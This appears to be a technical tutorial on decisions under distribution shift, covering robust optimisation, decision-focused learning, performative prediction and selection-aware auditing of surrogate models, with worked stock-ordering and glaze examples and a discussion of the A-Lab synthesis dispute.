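The inputs can change while their relation to the outcome stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. In summer the temperature reaches 30 °C, the model predicts 160 and the shop orders 177. If the straight line holds at 30 °C, the expected cost is still 28.0. But if demand rises by 6 per degree above 20 °C, the true mean is 180, the order is 20 units too low and the expected cost is 45.1. Covariate shift therefore harms a recomputed decision only through errors the model already had. A fixed decision, such as a standing order for 117, can lose value even if the model is perfect.

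The usual remedy is to weight each training example by how common its input is now, divided by how common it was in the training data. If hot days were 5% of the data and are now 50%, each hot day gets a weight of ten. Weighting can't help with temperatures that are missing from the data.

The relation between input and outcome can also change, often called concept drift. If a competitor opens next door and takes 20 units of demand at every temperature, the model still predicts 100 at 15 °C, but the true mean falls to 80 and the cost is 38.1. The temperatures look normal, so monitoring only the inputs would miss the change. The shop needs new demand figures to detect it, and reweighting the old ones would not help.

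Finally, the decision itself can change the outcomes or the data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining on new data is the natural response to the first two kinds of change, but here each new model changes the data used to train the next one.

### The worst distribution within a given distance

A user who expects a change but does not know which one can plan for a range of distributions. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision with the best guaranteed average:

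maximise over x the lowest value of E[f(x, w)] over all distributions of w within distance ε of the data

A worst-case search over implementation error protects against changes to x. Here x stays fixed and the conditions w are uncertain. The user must choose the radius ε and the distance measure.

The KL divergence, which developers use to limit how much tuning changes a language model, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. It doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by m, their KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). For the fall in mean demand from 100 to 80, with a standard deviation of 20, the divergence is 0.5. It would be 50 if the standard deviation were 2.

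This causes a problem when the starting point is a list of recorded values. If the shop has recorded demands of 90, 100 and 110, a distribution that includes 101 is infinitely far away, so a KL ball contains only reweightings of the three recorded values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that if the true distribution is continuous, no KL ball around the data contains it.

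The Wasserstein-1 distance instead treats the two distributions as equal piles of sand and measures the smallest average distance the grains must move to turn one pile into the other. For the fall in mean demand it is 20, since every day's demand moves down by 20 units, and it would still be 20 if the standard deviation were 2.

The Wasserstein-1 distance limits how much the expected cost can rise. Let c(D) be the cost when demand is D, with Lipschitz constant L. Take any plan that pairs each old demand D with a new demand D′. Then

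E[c(D′)] − E[c(D)] = E[c(D′) − c(D)] ≤ L × E|D′ − D|

This is true of every plan, including the cheapest, for which E|D′ − D| is the Wasserstein-1 distance. So for every distribution within a radius ε of the old one,

expected cost ≤ old expected cost + Lε

For the shop, L is 4, the cost per unit of shortage. When the mean falls by 20, the upper bound on the rise in cost is 80, while the actual rise is 10.1. The bound is valid but loose because it covers every change of that size.

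### When the robust order is the old order

For stock ordering, some change within the radius does reach the bound. Normal demand always has some probability p of exceeding the order. Move all of that upper part higher by ε/p and leave the rest alone. The Wasserstein-1 distance is p × ε/p = ε, and the expected cost rises by p × 4ε/p = 4ε. The worst expected cost of an order Q is therefore exactly

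(expected cost of Q under the old demand) + 4ε

The extra term is the same for every order, so the best order is still 117 whether the radius is 1, 10 or 1,000. The shop can solve the robust problem and call its order robust, but the order is the same one it had before.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove in general that if the cost is convex in the uncertain quantity, and that quantity can take any real value, the worst case is the sample average plus ε times the maximum steepness. They note that the decision does not depend on ε when the steepness is the same for every decision, as with the newsvendor cost. They suggest this could explain why solutions fitted directly to the sample do surprisingly well on such problems.

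That is a fair reading if the worry is a small sample, but if it is a real change in demand, the result mostly shows that the Wasserstein-1 ball describes such a change poorly. With a radius of 10, the ball includes a distribution in which one day in a thousand has 10,000 units of extra demand. No sensible order protects against that, so the worst case adds the same amount to the cost of every sensible order. A ceiling on demand does not necessarily help. If demand could never exceed 200, the order would still be 117 for any radius up to about 14, because demand could still rise on the busiest fifth of days.

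Other problems behave differently because the decision affects the steepness. In a portfolio, putting everything in one asset makes the result very sensitive to that asset's return. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, with the usual norms, the robust portfolio approaches an equal split across assets as the radius grows. In their simulations with ten assets, increasing the radius improved results on new data up to a point, then made them worse.

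Their theory also gives a radius that should be large enough to include the true distribution with a chosen confidence, but it shrinks very slowly as data are added. With ten uncertain quantities, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tries several values on held-out data. This works for sampling error, but the held-out data all come from before the change, so they can't show how large a radius next year's demand requires. The user has to judge that from past changes or knowledge of the business.

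### A perturbation set that changes the order

*A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts the Wasserstein-1 ball with the stricter type-∞ ball, in which no part of the distribution can move further than ε. Each day's demand can then rise or fall by at most ε, which rules out a scenario where one day in a thousand has an absurd level of demand.

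For a day with demand D, the most harmful change is either upwards, for a cost of 4(D + ε − Q), or downwards, for a cost of Q − D + ε. The upward change does more harm if D is above Q − 0.6ε. One more unit in the order then saves 4 on the days above this point and wastes 1 on the days below it, so the balance becomes

4 × P(D > Q − 0.6ε) = P(D ≤ Q − 0.6ε)

The solution is Q = 116.8 + 0.6ε. With ε = 10, the shop orders 123.

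| Situation | Cost of ordering 117 | Cost of ordering 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand as in the data | 28.0 | 29.1 |
| Worst case, each day off by up to 10 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Mean rises to 120 | 45.1 | 36.0 |
| Mean falls to 80 | 38.1 | 43.4 |

The robust order costs little extra if nothing changes and helps a lot if demand rises. But it makes a fall in demand more expensive, because it guards against shortages, which dominate the worst case. A shop that expects demand to fall should include a fall in the set. If demand stays normal and its mean can be anywhere from 80 to 100, the order with the lowest worst-case cost is about 107.5. Its expected cost over that range is at most 31.4, compared with at most 38.1 for the original order. The direction of the possible change matters more here than the radius of a symmetric ball, which treats rises and falls alike.

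Liu (2026) argues in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that standard distances between distributions need rethinking when a decision depends on them, because they were not designed with decisions in mind.

### Training a model on its decisions

Many systems predict the unknown numbers in an optimisation problem and then solve it, an approach called predict-then-optimise. A delivery firm, for example, predicts travel times and then computes the fastest route. Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the resulting decision instead of the accuracy of the prediction.

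Let v be the true values of the options, v̂ the predicted values, and x*(v) the best decision when the values are v. The decision-based loss, known as the SPO loss (for "smart predict, then optimise"), is the regret

v·x*(v) − v·x*(v̂)

Suppose two jobs are worth 10 and 8 and a firm can do only one. If a model predicts 9 and 9.5, its errors are small, but the firm picks the wrong job and earns 2 less than it could have. With predictions of 20 and 1, the errors are much larger, but the firm still picks the better job.

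This loss is hard to train on, because a small change in the prediction usually leaves the decision the same and the gradient is zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore introduced a convex upper bound, SPO+. In terms of maximisation it is

max over x of (2v̂ − v)·x − (2v̂ − v)·x*(v)

For the prediction of 9 and 9.5, the adjusted values 2v̂ − v are 8 and 11, so the loss is 11 − 8 = 3, which is more than the true regret of 2. The loss is zero only if the prediction ranks the two jobs correctly and the predicted gap between them is at least half the true gap.

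Regret is not enough if the prediction also enters a constraint, because the decision may turn out to be impossible. Im, Benslimane and Grigas (2025), in *Smart Surrogate Losses for Contextual Stochastic Linear Optimization with Robust Constraints*, extend the loss to this case. Their method has four steps:

1. Predict the constraint's unknown coefficients, and use conformal prediction on held-out data to draw a ball around the prediction that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability.
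2. Require the decision to satisfy the constraint for every set of coefficients in the ball.
3. Measure regret against the best decision for someone who knew the true coefficients. If the true coefficients are outside the ball, the loss is set to the largest regret possible.
4. Train on the convex version of this loss, using only the examples whose true coefficients are inside their ball, because the upper bound is valid only there.

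Leaving examples out in step 4 itself creates a covariate shift, since the model errs more often for some inputs than for others. Im and colleagues correct it by reweighting the remaining examples. The correction assumes that the values and the constraint coefficients are independent given the input. This assumption would fail if, say, heavier items tended to be worth more in ways the input does not explain.

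They tested the method on simulated data. In a knapsack problem, where the aim is to fill a limited capacity with the most valuable mix of items, solutions based directly on the predicted weights exceeded the capacity in 45% of cases, about as often as one would expect for solutions right at a limit. With the ball, the rate was 0.02% for models trained on the new loss, models trained on squared error, and random forests, so the improvement came from the ball rather than the new loss.

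When the relation between inputs and values was simple, training with squared error led to decisions about as good as those from the decision-based loss, or slightly better. As the relation became more complicated, the decision-based loss consistently led to better decisions, both in the knapsack problem and in a problem of buying ores to make brass. The models were linear and could not fit the complicated relations, so it helped to focus training on the errors that affect the decision.

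The ball's guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the held-out data, as they did in the experiments. It does not cover a change after deployment, despite the word "robust" in the method's name. If a supplier's ores change, the ball may be in the wrong place. Im and colleagues list two further limits: the objective has to be linear, and the method learns the ball separately from the values.

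### Decision-focused models under shift

Training a model for one decision problem can be a disadvantage when that problem changes. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) trained several models on one set of constraints and tested them on another, while keeping the data-generating process the same. In a shortest-path problem, the test swapped the origin and destination across the grid. The existing decision-focused methods became much worse, while ordinary squared-error training appeared to be the most robust. The paper suggests that the decision-focused models had memorised good paths instead of learning the cost of each road. This is plausible, because a road that is never on a competitive route doesn't affect the decision-based loss, so training does nothing to make the model predict that road's cost accurately.

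The same paper tightened the capacity in a knapsack problem from 0.5 to 0.3 and allowed negative holdings in a portfolio problem. Its method, PEAR, degraded least among the decision-focused methods in all three tests. These are the developers' own results. The comparison with squared error on the shortest path is more useful to a user who expects the constraints to change.

*Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning* (2026) turns the idea into a testable hypothesis. If two models make equally good decisions on the training task, the one with more accurate predictions should lose less when the task changes. The paper sets up tests on portfolios, video recommendation and energy storage, and states that its theorems do not imply the hypothesis.

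A system that sees the outcome after every decision can also keep learning. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) gives two algorithms that update the model after each round, with guarantees that are reportedly the first for this setting. In simulations, the algorithms did better than online versions of squared-error and SPO training in both stable and changing environments. Both algorithms need feedback on every decision, which is available to a shop but not to an engineer who has already built a bridge.

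Current evidence favours a decision-based loss when the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere and the decision problem is fixed. If the constraints are likely to change, training for accurate predictions is safer, or should at least be tested for comparison.

### Is the old decision still good enough?

Changing a deployed decision can be slow and expensive, so the user needs to know when it is worthwhile. A statistical test can detect a change in the data, but not whether a new decision would be better. In the stock example, the shift to a mean of 91.6 and a standard deviation of 30 is easy to detect, but the best order is still 117. Monitoring the cost is not enough either. That shift raises the cost to 42.0, and a new order would not reduce it. The fall in the mean to 80 raises the cost only to 38.1, but a new order would save 10.1.

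Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose testing the avoidable loss directly. Their method, RADAR, works as follows:

1. If the decision maker's priorities are unknown, infer them by finding the priorities under which the deployed decision was closest to optimal on the old data.
2. Split the new data at random into two halves, and compute the best decision for the first half.
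3. On the second half, calculate how much more the old decision costs than the new one on average. Recommend a change if this difference exceeds a tolerance τ by more than chance would explain.

The split in step 2 prevents selection error. After the shop's mean demand falls to 80, the difference in daily cost between ordering 117 and ordering 97 has a mean of 10.1 and a standard deviation of about 25. With τ = 0 and a 5% false alarm rate, the second half of the data must cover about 37 days to give an 80% chance of detecting the loss, so the shop needs two to three months of data in total.

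Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on simulated problems, a capacity allocation task and the planning of police zones. They report that it distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones more reliably than tests that ignore the decision. The decision matters because the old boundary between two police districts remains the best one if demand grows evenly across the city, but not if the same demand moves to one corner.

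The first step assumes that the deployed decision was optimal, which a surrogate optimum may not be. If a faulty model had led the shop to order 130, the method would infer that a shortage costs the shop 14 times as much as a leftover, because 130 is the best order at that ratio. It would then evaluate every later order by that ratio, treating the original mistake as a preference. A user who knows the costs should enter them directly instead of inferring them.

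### When the decision changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. In its setup, the distribution of the data depends on the model's parameters. Retraining means collecting data under the current model, fitting a new model to those data, deploying it and repeating. A model is *stable* if retraining returns the same model, so that it is the best fit to the data that result from deploying it.

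They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three numbers satisfy

s < γ/β

Here s is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters θ change by d, the data distribution moves by at most s·d in Wasserstein-1 distance. The number γ is a lower limit on the curvature of the training loss in θ, and a larger γ means that the data determine the model more precisely. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

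If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it can also cycle. Suppose an app predicts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. If the prediction is at least one half, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, and if it is lower, they all take the road and cause a jam. Retraining then alternates forever between predictions of 1 and 0. A prediction of one half has the lowest possible loss, but no stable model exists, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes of the same kind of example. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail for any positive s, however small, if the loss has no minimum curvature.

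The condition is hard to check in practice. Comparing the data from two deployed models gives only a lower limit on s, because another pair might have shifted the data more. With finite samples, the theorem for repeated refitting requires s to be below half of γ/β and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that, under related assumptions, fitting each new model to data from the last two deployments, instead of only the latest, lowers the bound on each change by 13%. Retraining can then converge in some cases that the earlier guarantee does not cover. Using more than five past deployments makes the bound worse.

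Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. There are two types of case, X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the actual chance is ½ + μX + sθX, so the prediction pushes the outcome in its own direction. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − s), but the model with the lowest squared error on the data it causes has θ = μ/(1 − 2s). With μ = s = 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The second model exaggerates the coin's bias, which lowers its error by making the outcomes easier to predict. A bank that lowered its error this way would push some customers towards default, so the lowest prediction error is not necessarily the right goal either.

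In the coin example the difference in error is tiny. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best one are always close if the loss does not change steeply with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable model can be the worst one possible, by an arbitrarily large margin, even when retraining is guaranteed to converge. In a simple example, the loss is θ²/2 − yθ and the outcome y is always 0.75θ. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges steadily to zero. But the loss from deploying a model is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4, which is highest at zero. Every round therefore makes the result worse, although each new model is the best fit to the latest data.

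The shop can fall into a milder version of this trap if it records sales instead of demand. On days when it sells out, recorded sales equal the order, even if customers wanted more. With an order of 117, recorded sales have a mean of 97.8 and a standard deviation of 16.7. If the shop fits a normal distribution to these sales and treats it as demand, its next order is 112. Later orders fall to about 110, then 108, and settle at about 106.5. Refitting to the sales from that order gives the same order again, but its true expected cost is 32.3, 15% above the best possible. Although demand never changed, monitoring only sales would suggest that it had fallen.

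More retraining cannot correct this, because the data never include the missing information. The shop could record when it sells out and allow for the unmet demand on those days, or occasionally order far more than it expects to sell and see how much customers buy.

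## How to check a solution before relying on it

The shop that refits its model to its own sales finds nothing wrong, because its earlier orders affect those sales. An analyst can make the same mistake before a solution is used, by checking it with the surrogate that was used to find it.

### What counts as evidence

Ma and Zhao divide a search into proposal and certification. Proposal includes everything that affects which input to try next, such as training the surrogate and generating candidates. Certification includes deciding which candidates to rule out, when to stop, which solution to report and what value to claim for it. Their *separation principle* allows any use of predictions in proposal but requires certification to be based only on true evaluations.

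Some search programs break this rule by adding the surrogate's predictions to the data as if they were measurements. Suppose catalyst A has a true yield of 20% and catalyst B has 80%, but the surrogate predicts the reverse. The program keeps a confidence interval for each catalyst, centred on the average of its recorded values, and selects a catalyst once its interval is entirely above the other. In each round it records the surrogate's prediction for both catalysts, so the averages stay at 80% for A and 20% for B. If the intervals extend 100/√k percentage points either side of the average after k rounds, they separate after 12 rounds, and the program selects A, the worse catalyst, without running any experiments.

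The yields are invented, but the argument is Ma and Zhao's proof that no guarantee can cover programs of this kind. Repeated measurements justify a narrower interval because their independent errors average out, but twelve copies of one prediction all have the same error, so averaging them does not reduce it.

If the intervals use only true evaluations, the conclusions hold with the stated confidence however bad the surrogate is, because only measurement noise can make an interval miss the true value, and the surrogate doesn't affect that noise. A bad surrogate can still waste evaluations on poor candidates. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a search guided by a good surrogate reached the target quality after 94 true evaluations, compared with 204 for random proposals. A search guided by a surrogate trained on the worse half of the data did worse than random proposals for most of the 340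 evaluations, but it always returned a solution that the oracle had evaluated.

Predictions can still be used as evidence despite the two-catalyst case. A tester who has compared predictions with true evaluations can correct them or widen the intervals to allow for their errors, as Ma and Zhao accept.

True evaluations can also mislead if they are noisy. If a chemist measures ten equally good finalists once each and reports the highest result, that result will usually be too high because she picked it for being the highest. She should measure the winner again and report only the new result.

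Proving that a solution is the best on a list can take a very large number of evaluations. On a list of 1,152 candidates with noisy evaluations, Ma and Zhao's full procedure used an average of 480,555 evaluations to certify a choice to within 5% of the range of values. It was right in all ten runs, but most users only need to know that the surrogate's choices are good enough.

### Two audits

A user who needs only one design should evaluate it directly. An audit is worthwhile when the user will select many designs with the surrogate and wants to know how often they will perform worse than predicted.

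Suppose a firm uses a surrogate to choose a glaze for each customer from a pool of 1,000 random recipes. A selection fails if the glaze is weaker than predicted by more than an agreed margin. One way to check the surrogate is to evaluate random recipes and estimate p, the share that it overestimates by more than the margin. A *selection-aware audit* instead copies what the firm will do:

1. Draw a new pool of 1,000 recipes.
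2. Let the surrogate score them all, and take the recipe with the highest prediction.
3. Evaluate only that recipe with the oracle, and record whether it fails.
4. Repeat with another pool.

The two audits can give very different results because selection can make a rare error common. In the worst case, every seriously overestimated recipe has a higher prediction than all the others, so the failure rate is the chance that a pool of N contains at least one:

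q = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ Np when Np is small

If the surrogate seriously overestimates one recipe in 20,000, up to 4.9% of selections from pools of 1,000 can fail.

The tester can't tell from a random audit whether the errors are at the top of the ranking, and so has to assume that they are. To show that the failure rate is below ρ = 5%, the tester must then show that p is below about ρ/N, or one in 20,000. This takes on the order of N/ρ = 20,000 evaluations, because a much smaller sample would probably contain no seriously overestimated recipes even if p were at that limit. For 95% confidence, the tester needs about 58,000 random recipes with no serious overestimate.

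The selection-aware audit directly measures q, the failure rate among selected designs. If 59 selected designs are tested and none fails, q is below 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The random audit needs about 1,000 times as many evaluations because each selected design comes from a search over 1,000 recipes, which tends to pick out the model's errors.

The firm should fix the number of rounds in advance. If it starts a new set of 59 after every failure, it will eventually get a set with no failures even if the surrogate is unreliable. If it wants to allow one failure, it needs 93 rounds to reach the same conclusion.

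A random audit can also reject a safe surrogate. One of Ma and Zhao's cautious models seriously overestimated 4.8% of candidates but never ranked any of them first in tests with pools of 100. For a failure rate of 1%, the random audit would have required that share to be below 0.01%.

### Missed opportunities need a larger audit

Passing the 59-round audit means that the selected glazes are usually about as strong as predicted, but not that the surrogate found the best recipe in each pool, because nobody tested the other 999 recipes.

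To check for missed recipes, Ma and Zhao add a second evaluation to each round. The tester draws one extra recipe at random and records whether it beats the selected one by more than the margin, which happens with probability s. If a pool contains a recipe that beats the selected one by more than the margin, removing it leaves the selection unchanged, so it can be treated like the extra recipe. Any of the N recipes could be the better one, so the chance of missing such a recipe is at most about Ns.

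Showing that this chance is below 5% for a pool of 1,000 takes about 60,000 rounds, or 120,000 evaluations. The audit is also conservative, since even a perfect surrogate can fail it when a new random recipe beats the best one in an earlier pool.

Ma and Zhao prove that any audit giving this guarantee needs at least on the order of N/ρ evaluations in the worst case. Suppose the surrogate gives low predictions to half of all recipes, but one tiny group among them is excellent. The search never selects from that half, so its selections provide no information about it, and the tester has to look for the group without guidance.

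### Results on tasks with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on the same 432 surrogates and three fully known tasks that they used to test R-squared. One task had 1,152 settings for a learning algorithm, another had 576, and the third was the benchmark of neural-network designs. Some surrogates learned from a sample of all candidates and others only from the worse half.

The table compares the two-evaluation audit with R-squared by the size of each one's rank correlation with regret.

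| Task | Training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings | All candidates | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,152 settings | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 576 settings | All candidates | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 576 settings | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Network designs | All candidates | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Network designs | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

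The correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 are less impressive than they look because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, an audit with thousands of rounds nearly reproduces the performance it is supposed to predict. The results for 120 rounds (240 evaluations) are more useful, and the audit still predicts performance better than R-squared does in every row. 120 rounds are enough to rank surrogates, but not to guarantee a low chance of missing a better candidate.

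They also measured how many evaluations an audited surrogate saves when the aim is to find network designs in the top 1%. Random drawing needs 100 evaluations for each such design. The surrogate's choice from a pool of 100 was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so it needed about four evaluations per design, a 25-fold saving. Including the 200 evaluations used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it, the saving is 14-fold for a project that needs 100 designs and 6-fold for one that needs 25, and the surrogate breaks even at about four designs. But random drawing is a weak baseline, and a good search that used only true evaluations could close part of the gap.

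Safety margins based on random candidates can fail for selected ones. Ma and Zhao used conformal prediction on 120 evaluated random candidates to set a floor that the true value should fall below at most 20% of the time. The floor worked about as intended for new random candidates, but the true values of selected candidates fell below it up to 99% of the time, depending on the surrogate. A floor based on 120 selected candidates failed at most 15% of the time.

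If a surrogate fails an audit, the best way to fix it is to correct its highest predictions first. On artificial test functions, Ma and Zhao replaced wrong predictions with true values until the surrogate passed. This took 50 to 530 corrections when they started with the highest predictions, but correcting in random order never succeeded within 6,400.

All this evidence comes from one preprint. The paper's main motivation is chemistry and materials, but none of its tasks involves a physical experiment or includes implementation error. The selections also came from random pools. A gradient search can go much further from the data, and to audit one, a tester would have to repeat the whole search from new random starts and evaluate each result.

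### When an audit lapses

An audit applies only to the trained surrogate, source of candidates and true function it used. Retraining the surrogate invalidates the audit, because two models trained in the same way can behave very differently. Ma and Zhao trained two cautious models with the same method and settings. The true value fell below its guaranteed level in 30% of one model's selections but hardly ever in the other's.

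For 60 linear models, the distance between the top-ranked candidates and the training data was a good but imperfect way to spot harmful models without new evaluations. A harmful model had the larger distance in 97% of comparisons with a harmless one. For boosted trees, the same measure was no better than chance, although only seven of those models were harmful.

The failure rate can also rise if the source of candidates changes. If a share β of the candidates comes from a new source, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one of them is at most Nβ, so the failure rate could rise by up to Nβ. With pools of 100, a change in 1% of the candidates brings Nβ to 1, and the original guarantee no longer limits the failure rate.

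Ma and Zhao found much slower deterioration in practice. They set a floor so that at most 20% of selections should fall below it, then added weak network designs to the pools. The failure rate first exceeded 20% when the change affected about a fifth of the candidates, and reached 27% for the worst surrogate when it affected 39%. Repeating the audit with 120 evaluations brought the rate back below 20% in all 48 cases. Users can rarely measure β, so repeating the audit is safer than estimating how much of the old guarantee still holds.

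### Auditing the design as it will be realised

Ma and Zhao evaluate each selected design exactly as specified. Their method can be extended to implementation error, though this is an inference from their argument that they did not test. After x̂ is selected using the surrogate, the tester draws a perturbation δ from the errors expected in use, evaluates f(x̂ + δ), and records a failure if the result is below the required value.

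Each round still ends in success or failure, so the calculation is the same if the rounds are independent, but the failure rate now reflects both model error and implementation error. If a surrogate's selections all resembled peak B in the four-bump example, an audit at the exact settings would show no problem, but an audit that included implementation errors would show many failures.

The errors in the audit have to match those that occur in use. If the firm's test kiln is more accurate than its production kiln, the tester should deliberately set it off target. Firing all 59 glazes in one kiln on one day would not give independent rounds, because every glaze would be subject to the same kiln error.

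The tester can also look for the worst case by evaluating the perturbation with the lowest predicted value. This respects the separation principle because the tester uses the surrogate only to choose which perturbation to evaluate.

### The dispute over A-Lab's compounds

A check can still go wrong if software misinterprets the measurements. In November 2023, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had attempted 58 new inorganic compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. The targets came from computer predictions. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients and recorded each product's x-ray diffraction pattern, a set of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software then checked whether the pattern matched the target.

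In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one serious problem in 35 of the 36 products they counted as full successes. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly. In 24 cases, there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and a known compound had the same elements randomly mixed over the same positions.

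For example, the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel atoms in separate, regular positions. That arrangement should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The spacing of the atoms matched a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data in support of the compounds and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do by itself.

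In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After analysing the patterns again by hand, they upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* gives 36 compounds from 57 targets, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%.

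The critics were right that the original paper had not shown the compounds to be new to science. The two sides still disagree about how many compounds the software identified correctly. Part of this disagreement is probably about whether a product with the right elements in a random arrangement counts as the target. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published plots, and they don't claim their fits are definitive. The A-Lab team had the original data but was judging its own work, although reviewers assessed the new analysis.

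A-Lab made and measured its compounds, but this did not fully satisfy the separation principle because the software used to identify them could mistake a known material for the target. When software interprets the measurements, an expert should check some of the results, including whether a more ordinary explanation fits the data equally well.

### What to report

Anyone relying on a solution needs to know what its developer tested and how. The table lists the minimum information required, with an invented example report from the ceramics firm.

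| Item | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | "Robust" means little without the type and size of change | Temperature off by up to 10 °C and firing time by up to 6 minutes, together |
| Method | Random trials, gradient searches and exact searches support different claims | Gradient search on the surrogate from 20 random starts, which gives no proof of the worst case |
| True evaluations | Only these measure the true value and the true fall | Three firings at the chosen setting and eight at the worst settings found, with all 11 results listed |
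| Number of candidates searched | Selection error grows with the size of the search | 50,000 settings scored by the surrogate and six finalists fired, with the winner fired again afterwards |
| Conditions of validity | Retraining or a change in conditions can invalidate the result | This version of the surrogate, the current clay supplier and kilns serviced within the past year |

The firm should report predicted and measured strengths separately and include every firing, including the unsuccessful ones. A developer who had no access to the oracle should say so and describe the result as a prediction.
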